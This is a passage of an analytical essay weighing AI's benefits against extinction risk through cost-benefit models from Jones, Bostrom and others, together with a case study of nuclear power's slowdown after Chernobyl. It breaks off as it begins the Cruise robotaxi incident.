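By 2026 Pinker was separating AI safety, which he supports, from predictions of doom. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) accepts that the dangers are real but suggests that "doomerism" may be counterproductive, and *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) continues the argument at length. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) finds that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 25 to 30 percent, and Pinker calls such figures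 "moods with decimal points". This is a fair complaint about the precision of the estimates but a weaker argument against precautions, which can be worth taking even if the risk is far lower than Alexander thinks.

### Making a good bet better

Suppose an AI project has a 98 percent chance of bringing benefits worth 100 and a 2 percent chance of ending in a disaster that loses 1,000. On average the benefits are worth 98 and the losses 20, so the project is worth 78, and Veloso would be right to say that the benefits outweigh the risks. But suppose a precaution would halve the chance of disaster and reduce the project's value by 5. The project would then be worth 99 − 10 − 5 = 84, so refusing the precaution because the benefits already outweigh the risks would lose 6.

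The same calculation works for other numbers. If B is the benefit, L the loss and p the chance of disaster, the project is worth

(1 − p)B − pL = B − p(B + L).

A precaution that lowers p by an amount d, at a cost of c, therefore adds d(B + L) − c. The formula includes the benefit, B, because, as Russell says, a disaster would destroy it too. So the more good AI can do, the more valuable it is to make AI safe. The gain does not depend on the original level of risk, p. In the example, taking one percentage point off the risk is worth 11, whether the risk starts at 2 percent or 50 percent.

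This is why a critic cannot rebut a proposal to reduce risk by pointing to a favourable total. The critic has to show that the precaution costs too much or does too little. If halving the risk cost 12, the project would be worth 99 − 10 − 12 = 77, which is less than it would be worth without the precaution. A precaution that costs 5 also fails if it lowers the risk only from 2 percent to 1.6 percent, because that reduction is worth 4.4.

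Further precautions usually bring less and less. The table shows what happens if each halving of the risk costs another 5.

| Chance of disaster | Average benefit | Average loss | Spent on precautions | Value of the project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 98 | 20 | 0 | 78 |
| 1% | 99 | 10 | 5 | 84 |
| 0.5% | 99.5 | 5 | 10 | 84.5 |
| 0.25% | 99.75 | 2.5 | 15 | 82.25 |

Halving the risk a second time is barely worthwhile, and halving it a third time is a mistake. So someone can reasonably support the early precautions and oppose the later ones.

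Andreessen's point about delay fits into the same calculation. If the precaution is a delay, people lose benefits while they wait, including the lives of patients who die in the meantime. A delay that halves the risk in the example is worthwhile if it loses no more than about 11 of the 100 in benefits. But a delay can also raise the risk by letting a less careful developer get there first. If that added one percentage point to the chance of disaster, it would cancel the whole gain in safety, and the delay would only reduce the benefits.

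People who want to slow AI down generally think that little would be lost by doing so. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" beside those of regulating too little. She also thinks a halt would be unlikely to last extremely long. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let her put the fire out in case they can never get warm again. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, as saying that he and most of the signers he knows want only a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's.

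A rule that slows AI development without making anything safer is a waste, even if it does little harm. Grace expects badly chosen regulations to do this often, and she considers the harm small. That is reasonable if slower progress itself gives safety researchers time to catch up, but otherwise the rule achieves nothing.

The numbers in the example are invented, and 2 percent is lower than many researchers' estimates. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. At 10 percent, the project in the example is worth 90 − 100 = −10, and Veloso's claim fails. But if a precaution halves that risk and takes 5 from the project's value, the project is worth 95 − 50 − 5 = 40. Safety work can therefore make a project worth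 doing, which gives people who want the benefits of AI a reason to fund it.

### Who gains and who takes the risk

These totals combine gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs objects to this in his notes on Andreessen's essay. He writes that if the harms people worry about happen, progress in some other field will not offset them, because "This isn't double-entry bookkeeping".

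Andreessen has a good argument that the gains will spread widely. A company makes the most money by selling to as many people as possible, so it keeps lowering its prices, and customers end up with most of the value. This happened with cars, radio and mobile phones, and in 2023 anyone could already use advanced chatbots for free. He adds that companies must compete in a free market for this to happen.

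Even so, the people who build AI stand to gain and lose different amounts from everyone else. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Suppose that the developer in the example receives 30 of the 100 in benefits but would suffer only 10 of the 1,000 in losses, while the public receives the other 70 in benefits and would suffer the other 990 in losses.

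| Chance of disaster | Value to the developer | Value to the public | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 29.2 | 48.8 | 78 |
| 10% | 26 | −36 | −10 |

At a 2 percent risk, both the developer and the public can expect to gain. At 10 percent, the developer can still expect to gain, but the public would be better off without the project. The developer also has too little reason to be careful. Cutting the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent is worth 10.6 to the public but only 0.4 to the developer, so the developer would not spend 5 on it. Economists give this mismatch as a standard reason for regulation, or for making companies pay for the damage they cause.

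The division of benefits and risks is less one-sided if the disaster is extinction, because the developer's staff would die with everybody else. But the staff chose to take the risk, while most of the people exposed to it have had no say. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Someone with that estimate might stay at the company to reduce the risk.

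People might not agree about what counts as a benefit. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, argues that some people at AI companies are utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible whoever has it, and that they imagine a universe full of blissful AIs. He fears that they might risk human extinction to get it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns against Anthropic, so his account of other people's motives needs some caution. But he is right that if the happiness of future machines counts as a benefit, the benefits can outweigh the harms even when the outcome is bad for every living human.

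In November 2026 his organization led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers reject what they call Anthropic's attempt to "amass power in the name of the greater good". Pinker signed it, as did Nate Soares, who warned on the 2015 panel that AI could be catastrophic, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development. The three disagree about how dangerous AI is but agree that one company should not make such decisions for everyone.

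Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar complaint about a plan that Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they could and use their lead to make it safe before less careful rivals caught up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin says that this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering race for power, since in both cases a group that thinks of itself as the good guys accelerates. He objects that even if AI turns out to be no more dramatic than the industrial revolution, a small group in one country could decide who shares in the prosperity.

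Nobody can get eight billion people to agree to anything, so consent cannot be an absolute requirement. A delay also harms people who have not agreed to it, such as patients who die before a cure arrives. Andreessen's supporters can fairly ask why only the risks of going fast should need consent. One answer is that extinction is permanent, while people can end a delay that turns out to be a mistake. That is a strong reason to be more careful about extinction, even though some patients would still die during a delay.

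The closest practical substitute for consent is a decision by governments that answer to voters. Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that slower progress would leave more time for public debate. Grace writes that some people around her think of the public as a wild god that would be dangerous to wake, and she disagrees. If American voters knowingly accepted a 2 percent risk to get new cures, the complaint about consent would be much weaker in the United States, but people in other countries would face the same risk without a vote.

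## How much risk the benefits could justify

Claiming that AI's benefits outweigh its risks means comparing higher incomes and better medicine with the death of everyone. Governments make smaller comparisons of this kind when they decide how much to spend on safer roads, and economists have a standard method for them. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied that method to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He found that, depending on the assumptions, people should either accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or never switch the AI on.

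### A rule for when to stop

Suppose a society can run an advanced AI for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Each year also carries a probability d of killing everyone, so humanity survives with probability e^(−dT). For simplicity, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume c forever. Let u(c) be how good a year of life is at consumption c, and let being dead count as zero. The society should then choose T to maximise

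e^(−dT) u(c).

Running the AI slightly longer lowers the chance of survival at the proportional rate d. It also improves life at the proportional rate g × u′(c)c/u(c), where u′(c) is the gain from one more unit of consumption. The society should stop when the two rates are equal, which happens when

u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g/d.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans typically value a life at about $10 million, and a 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so a year is worth about $250,000. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000, so the left side starts at about 6. If g is 10 percent (five times the usual American growth rate) and d is 1 percent, the right side is 10. The right side is larger, so starting the AI is worth the risk. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, and they should stop the AI once a year of life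 is worth ten years' consumption.

How soon that happens depends on the utility function, u. With today's consumption set at 1 and logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c, the value of a year of life is also 6 + ln c. This value reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which means consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10 percent growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

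Relative risk aversion measures how fast extra consumption loses its value, and it is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when c = 11/7, after consumption has grown by only 57 percent. The AI runs for 4.5 years, and the accepted risk is about 4 percent. If relative risk aversion is 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years, and the accepted risk is about 2 percent.

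### Why the curvature matters so much

Both utility functions give life today a value of 6, and they hardly differ for small gains. They differ enormously for large ones.

| Consumption | Value of life, logarithmic | Value of life, risk aversion of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 6.69 | 6.5 |
| 55 times today's | 10 | 6.98 |
| Infinite | Infinite | 7 |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life, so that value has no upper limit. With risk aversion of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and no amount of wealth can raise the value above 7. People who already have 6 can gain at most 1, so even infinite wealth would not justify more than a one-in-seven chance of losing everything. If they ran the AI for 40 years, they would average 0.67 × 6.98, or about 4.7, much less than the 6 they had without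 it.

Economists usually assume risk aversion above 1, and Jones gives a good reason to do so here. With risk aversion of 1 or less, a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a conclusion he finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds the same dividing line with a different model. If the value of life has an upper limit, a planner acting for humanity might refuse to develop AI that can do all human work unless the extinction risk is zero. In this model, only removing the limit can reverse that result.

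The rule also gives different answers for different people. A poor person gains more from extra consumption than a rich person does, so the gamble looks better to the poor person.

A common objection is that the risk figures are guesses, and Jones admits that his are "completely made up". At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/d is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so nobody should switch the AI on. *The A.I. Dilemma* covers yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent, and the other rows of this table come from the same formula.

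| Yearly risk | Logarithmic: years of AI | Logarithmic: total risk | Risk aversion of 2: years of AI | Risk aversion of 2: total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 940 | 61% | 27 | 2.6% |
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With logarithmic utility the objection is very strong, because the acceptable total risk could be anything from zero to about 63 percent. With risk aversion of 2 it is much weaker, because the acceptable total never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the yearly risk and growth rate. Someone who accepts that level of risk aversion can reject a 10 percent gamble for the sake of wealth without knowing the yearly risk. But *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts typical median expert forecasts of extinction at around 5 percent, which is close to the limit.

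The growth may also arrive later than the danger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth depends on automating nearly all the weak links in production, the tasks that still need people, but an attacker can do great harm by breaking one link. If AI adds only 2 percent to growth in a year with a 1 percent risk of extinction, g/d is 2, and the risk is worth taking only if that year prepares for much faster growth later.

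### Longer lives

Andreessen and Amodei hope for cures as well as wealth, and Jones finds that cures can justify much larger risks than wealth alone. In his second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which adopting the AI is better than never having it.

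| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If risk aversion is 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the limit on acceptable risk far more than making everybody infinitely rich would. Rich people get little from another car, but another century of life is worth roughly as much to them as the first. Jones writes that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units".

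This is the strongest form of the benefits objection, because it uses ordinary assumptions and still allows a risk of more than one in four. But it depends on the dangerous AI being the only way to get the cures. If safer systems could halve the death rate by themselves, and the dangerous one added only faster growth, the highest acceptable risk under Jones's formula would be about 4 percent instead of 29, with risk aversion of 2. So the dispute over whether the cures require the most dangerous systems or could come from narrower ones matters more here than the dispute over growth.

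The comparison also assumes that the alternative is never having the AI. Jones points out that it may be better to delay until researchers have made it safer, and his welfare formula can be extended to that case. With risk aversion of 2, an AI that halves the death rate but has a 20 percent chance of causing extinction is better adopted now than never, because the risk is below the 29 percent cutoff. But waiting ten years is better still if the risk falls below about 17 percent in that time. People lose little by waiting because they spend those ten years alive, in a world that is already fairly comfortable.

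*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added safety progress during a pause to Jones's model. Houlden later found an error in the code for choosing the best pause. In the corrected version, a pause is worthwhile in some cases where it was not in the original.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI is coming and asks how much people should pay to make it less dangerous. He starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent and to which the United States responded by giving up about 4 percent of its GDP through reduced economic activity. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

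That would be the right price for removing the whole risk, but spending might not work well. In Jones's baseline, a 1 percent chance of extinction arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. None of these estimates counts future generations.

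The baseline figure looks too high on Jones's own valuations. With GDP per head at $85,000, spending at that rate for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. Reducing the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, at $10 million a life, is worth about $33,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model compares the value of a whole remaining life with the cost of one year's spending instead of ten. When all ten years are counted, the same assumptions justify no spending until the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. They justify about 8 percent of GDP at a 5 percent risk, and 15.8 percent at a 10 percent risk.

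So very large spending is justified only if the risk is well above 1 percent or safety work is more effective than Jones assumes. Many AI researchers do put the risk that high. These figures also understate the case for cheap precautions, because the first safety projects are presumably much better value than the average project in a programme costing a year's GDP.

### Bostrom's case for people now alive

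Bostrom warned about the risks in *Superintelligence*, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a case for moving fairly quickly. He compares developing superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine changes radically.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that it cures ageing and keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once gives people more expected years than never launching it when

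(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as x is below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure compares launching now with never launching. It isn't a recommendation to launch, because waiting may be better. Bostrom therefore also models a case in which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying. In this version, people should wait until the risk has fallen to a level that depends on how fast research is reducing it. The last column of the table is calculated from his formula.

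| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Launch when risk reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |

The longest waits come when the risks are high and research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is slow, there is little point in waiting for it, and if it is fast, the wait is soon over.

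The best wait also depends on other assumptions. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, it is eight months. It rises to 2.6 years if people discount the future at 3 percent a year, and drops to nothing if life after superintelligence is twice as good as well. Bostrom then allows for people valuing later years less than earlier ones, which brings the wait back to 1.1 years. He assumes mild risk aversion, with a value of 0.26. Applied to unadjusted years, this makes a life of 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. Bostrom's model has no equivalent of Jones's ceiling on the value of wealth, which is a large part of why Bostrom can accept such high risks.

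### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8 percent of the world's eight billion. If superintelligence would stop nearly all deaths, delaying it by a year would mean about 62 million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run may delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to the AI Futures Project. If it delays cures by the same amount, at most about half a million more people would die, and a fall in extinction risk of less than a hundredth of a percentage point would offset those deaths.

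Bostrom's timing model uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, compared with the actual 0.8 percent. He gets the 2.5 percent by turning 40 years of remaining life into a constant rate, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. The 40-year average is about right, but most people now alive will die decades from now, so the model makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it is. With the actual rate in Bostrom's formula, the best wait for a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress is about 11 years instead of eight months. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the best wait is still clearly measured in years.

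Superintelligence is supposed to lower people's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so someone who is already that young and healthy loses almost no chance of survival by waiting a few years for it. An 85-year-old is much more likely to die during the wait. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict between young and old, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include the old and the sick, favours an earlier launch.

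He also accepts that the urgency depends on having no other cure. If people could foresee that weaker AI or ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Most people now alive would live to benefit from it, and researchers would have had those 50 years to make it safe.

### A short delay late in development

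Bostrom expects researchers to learn most about safety once they can study the actual system and use its abilities in their work. In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until it exists. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, and 5 percent for the five years after that. A 1.3-year pause once the system exists would therefore remove nearly half of the remaining risk, while another five years would remove less than a quarter of what is left.

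With these numbers, a starting risk of 20 percent justifies a pause of about nine months before deployment, and one of 50 percent justifies 1.3 years. If people could also choose how fast to reach the point where the pause begins, the best strategy at a starting risk of 20 percent would be what Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting there as quickly as possible and then pausing for 1.3 years.

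He also considers tests that reveal how dangerous the system is, in which case the best plan is to launch or wait depending on the results. Testing does not always lead to more caution. In one scenario it lengthens the average wait by a year and a half and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent, while in another it shortens the wait by two years, at a slightly higher risk.

The advice to hurry first holds only if nearly all the danger comes at the launch. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also counts two earlier dangers, operating each model and advancing to a stronger one. On this view, a developer that leaves its safety work until the end makes every earlier model less protected, and a late pause cannot undo a catastrophe that has already happened.

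Gan considers a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, in which development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A laboratory could instead put all its computing power into safety research first and then follow the same development path. Because its computing power keeps growing, a laboratory that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and can use more of them for safety. One such plan lowers the risk to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet its safety limit and deadline. Under this plan, customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years.

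Gan's result and Bostrom's both depend on how much a month of research reduces the risk, which, as Gan notes, nobody has measured. If it reduces the risk by almost nothing, waiting is pointless when the risk is low, and never launching is the best choice when the risk is very high. Bostrom also warns that a real pause could come too early, push work towards less careful developers or become permanent. He finds it more attractive for a leading company to use up its own lead, since that delay ends automatically when a rival catches up, though he thinks current leads are only a few months. For these reasons he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

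### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), where he counted everyone who might ever live. He argued that safety matters more than speed, even though a civilisation spread through space could support so many people that each second of delay loses an enormous number of possible lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years.

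One need not think about galaxies for future people to change the answer. Suppose extinction would prevent W years of future life for each person now alive, and that these years would happen with or without superintelligence. Launching now beats never launching when

(1 − x)(1,400 + W) > 40 + W,

so the highest acceptable risk is 1,360/(1,400 + W). With W at zero it is 97 percent, as before. It is 49 percent if W is 1,400, and 9 percent if W is 14,000. If humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for a million years, and every year counts equally, it is about 0.14 percent. Superintelligence might protect humanity from other disasters and so add to W, which would raise the limit, but the dangers it removed would have to be large to make much difference.

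In Jones's second model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't reduce mortality. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because a great many future people would live longer too. This second result assumes that the only choice is between AI now and no AI ever. Someone who cared that much about future generations would have good reason to wait a century for a safer version, which would still lengthen the lives of all later generations.

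The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accuses Bostrom of giving himself deniability by publishing the calculation for existing people and leaving the rest for later. He adds that existing people care about more than their own lifespans. He thinks most would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

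Commenters on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued over the same point. One objected that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and added that governments already plan for future generations when they store nuclear waste. Another answered that falling birth rates and weak climate policies suggest people care much more about those now alive, and cited a survey whose participants did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked plainly. Bostrom replied that he would not call the person-affecting view correct, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view.

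Both readers have a point, since people plainly give future generations some weight, but not equal weight. Even a modest weight can matter a lot when the future is long. If people counted a year of future life at a hundredth of a year of their own, a million more years of humanity would make W equal to 10,000, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 12 percent.

Governments can justify more safety work without settling how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. Shulman and Thornley argue against basing the case on the far future, because that reasoning would require extreme sacrifices from people now alive, which democratic governments cannot ask for. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use, is enough to show that states should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

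## Whether accidents or fear cost more of the benefits

Russell and Pinker both cite nuclear power as a technology that fell short of its promise. Pinker blames fear, while Russell blames the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which he says "severely curtailed the growth of the nuclear industry". Nuclear power is Russell's main example of people losing a technology's benefits because they failed to deal with its risks. If he is right, anyone who wants the benefits of AI should want more precautions, but if Pinker is right, they should also worry that warnings could create fear that holds AI back.

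### When nuclear building slowed

Russell writes that the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity (new reactors minus closures) per year from 1991 to 2010 as in the years just before Chernobyl. Published figures support this. Earth Policy Institute's *World Cumulative Installed Nuclear Electricity-Generating Capacity, 1970-2008* (2009) shows capacity rising from 170 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 1982 to 250 at the end of 1985, or about 27 GW a year. From the end of 1990 to the end of 2008 it rose from 328 to 372, or 2.4 GW a year, 9 percent of the earlier rate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also put the 1985 total at just under 250 GW, in an article reprinted in IAEA (2009). The IAEA counted 377 GW in operation at the end of 2024, so capacity has barely grown since 2008.

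The comparison is weaker evidence about the cause, because the reactors that started up in the early 1980s were decided on in the 1970s. A table in the agency's bulletin, IAEA (1987), lists both construction starts and grid connections. These are yearly averages of its figures.

| Years | Construction started (GW a year) | Connected to the grid (GW a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–76 | 31.7 | 13.7 |
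| 1977–78 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| 1979–82 | 18.0 | 14.3 |
| 1983–85 | 11.2 | 27.5 |

Reactor construction starts had already halved before Three Mile Island and were no lower in the four years from 1979. By 1983–85, builders were starting 11 GW of capacity a year and connecting more than 27 GW to the grid. Reactors often took seven years or more to build, so additions would have fallen by more than half around 1990 even without Chernobyl. That would account for about two-thirds of the drop in Russell's comparison. The estimate is rough, partly because the table leaves out plants that utilities had abandoned by 1987, and Three Mile Island may have influenced some decisions to abandon them.

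Chernobyl probably did make the slump worse. In 1986 the IAEA article predicted about 370 GW of capacity by 1990, barring cancellations or delays to planned projects. Capacity was only 328 GW in 1990 and did not reach 370 GW until 2005. According to the IAEA's annual report for 1986, the accident had not led any country to cancel its nuclear programme, but it may have contributed to some delays. The report also says there was "still no general upturn" in orders, so the shortage of orders predated the accident.

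### Demand, costs and regulation

Slower growth in demand explains much of the fall in nuclear orders. American utilities were used to demand doubling every ten years, but electricity consumption in the rich countries of the OECD grew by only 30 percent between 1974 and 1984. From 1975 American utilities cancelled more than 100 orders for nuclear plants. Over the same period they also cancelled 63 orders for coal-fired plants, which fear of radiation cannot explain. Nuclear Engineering International's *The future is changing* notes that there had been no lasting order for a reactor in the United States since 1973, six years before the Three Mile Island accident.

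Costs were rising too. The same 1987 issue of the IAEA bulletin describes how the first commercial plants exposed faults in the early designs, and how fixing them made later plants more expensive and slower to build. Some utilities could not manage such projects well. Rising costs are still a problem. The estimated cost of two reactors in the US state of Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction. *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites a French audit that put recent construction in France at more than $10 per watt, before interest.

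China is the exception. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, which summarises the same research, reports that Chinese construction costs fell and that the government approved an average of ten reactors a year between 2022 and 2025. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) counts ten construction starts worldwide in 2025, nine of them in China. So the accidents, including Fukushima, did not make nuclear expansion impossible. But China's government has much less to fear from voters and protesters, so China is a poor guide to what other countries could have done.

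Regulation is harder to treat as a cause separate from the accidents, because regulators tightened the rules partly in response to them. The cost of a new rule counts as a cost of the danger if the rule prevents meltdowns at a reasonable price, and as a cost of fear if it mainly reassures the public. Regulators have also changed their requirements while plants were half built, which makes safety improvements more expensive.

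### The Chernobyl study

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tried to measure what the slowdown after Chernobyl cost. They compared the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever had one. On average, each country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year afterwards. Over 38 years that comes to

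0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389 fewer reactors.

The 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 account for almost all of this.

To find out what those reactors would have done for people's health, they used satellite measurements of particles in the air from the early 2000s to 2020. The air over the nearest city became clearer after a nuclear plant opened, presumably because utilities burned less coal. From an index that links pollution to life expectancy, they calculated that one more plant saves about 816,000 years of life. Multiplied by the missing reactors, this gives a loss of about 318 million life years, 141 million of them in the United States. (These are years of life, not deaths.)

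They also looked at who encouraged the fear. Before Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards they voted against it more often, especially when the vote was close. Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began giving more speeches against nuclear power, but not against other threats to health. These are correlations, but coal's defenders probably did use the accident to encourage fear of nuclear power.

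Both Russell and Pinker can use this study. An accident in a Soviet reactor, of a design that American utilities did not use, helped to stop construction in America, which is how Russell says unmanaged risks destroy benefits. But it did so through fear, which may have caused far more deaths than the radiation did. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* cites the study's figures to argue for nuclear power. The plants that opened in the United States in the early 1980s were the last of those ordered in or before 1973, so the supply of new plants was running out anyway. The economist Alex Tabarrok therefore oversimplifies when he concludes from the study, in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), that Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants there.

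The figure of 389 reactors has the same problem. It depends on the assumption that without Chernobyl countries would have kept adding reactors at their earlier average rate, but construction starts had already collapsed before the accident. A related working paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. This explains how an accident could affect plants already under construction, but it does not explain the lack of new orders. The units also don't match, because the 389 are reactors and the pollution estimate is for whole power stations, many of which have several reactors.

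Another study gives a much lower estimate of the harm from pollution. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study* describes a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which closing every American reactor causes 5,200 extra deaths in a year. If each person who dies loses ten years of life, that is 52,000 life years for about 90 reactors. Makarin and colleagues' American total is 3.7 million life years annually for 173 missing reactors, or nearly 40 times as much per reactor. American coal plants were dirtier in the 1990s, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. Makarin and colleagues warn that their estimate "should not be interpreted literally".

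Even if the true loss per reactor is a fortieth of their figure and Chernobyl caused only a third of the slowdown, the loss is about 2.6 million life years, equivalent to some 260,000 deaths. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, estimated that radiation from the accident would eventually kill up to about 4,000 of the most exposed people, and higher estimates that cover all of Europe run to tens of thousands. The reaction to Chernobyl therefore probably caused more deaths than the accident itself.

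Makarin and colleagues left out the meltdowns that the extra reactors would have had, because meltdowns are too rare for them to estimate the number. But they did find that caution about new plants reduced safety in one way. Democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and by the usual engineering estimates newer designs are far less likely to suffer core damage.

Nuclear power also shows that Russell's conclusion, "there will be no benefits", is too strong for accidents of this size. Reactors generated about 1,400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1985 and more than 2,600 in 2024. Most of the expected growth never happened, but the world kept the reactors it had already built and ran them better.

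### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, is a closer case because its product was AI. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

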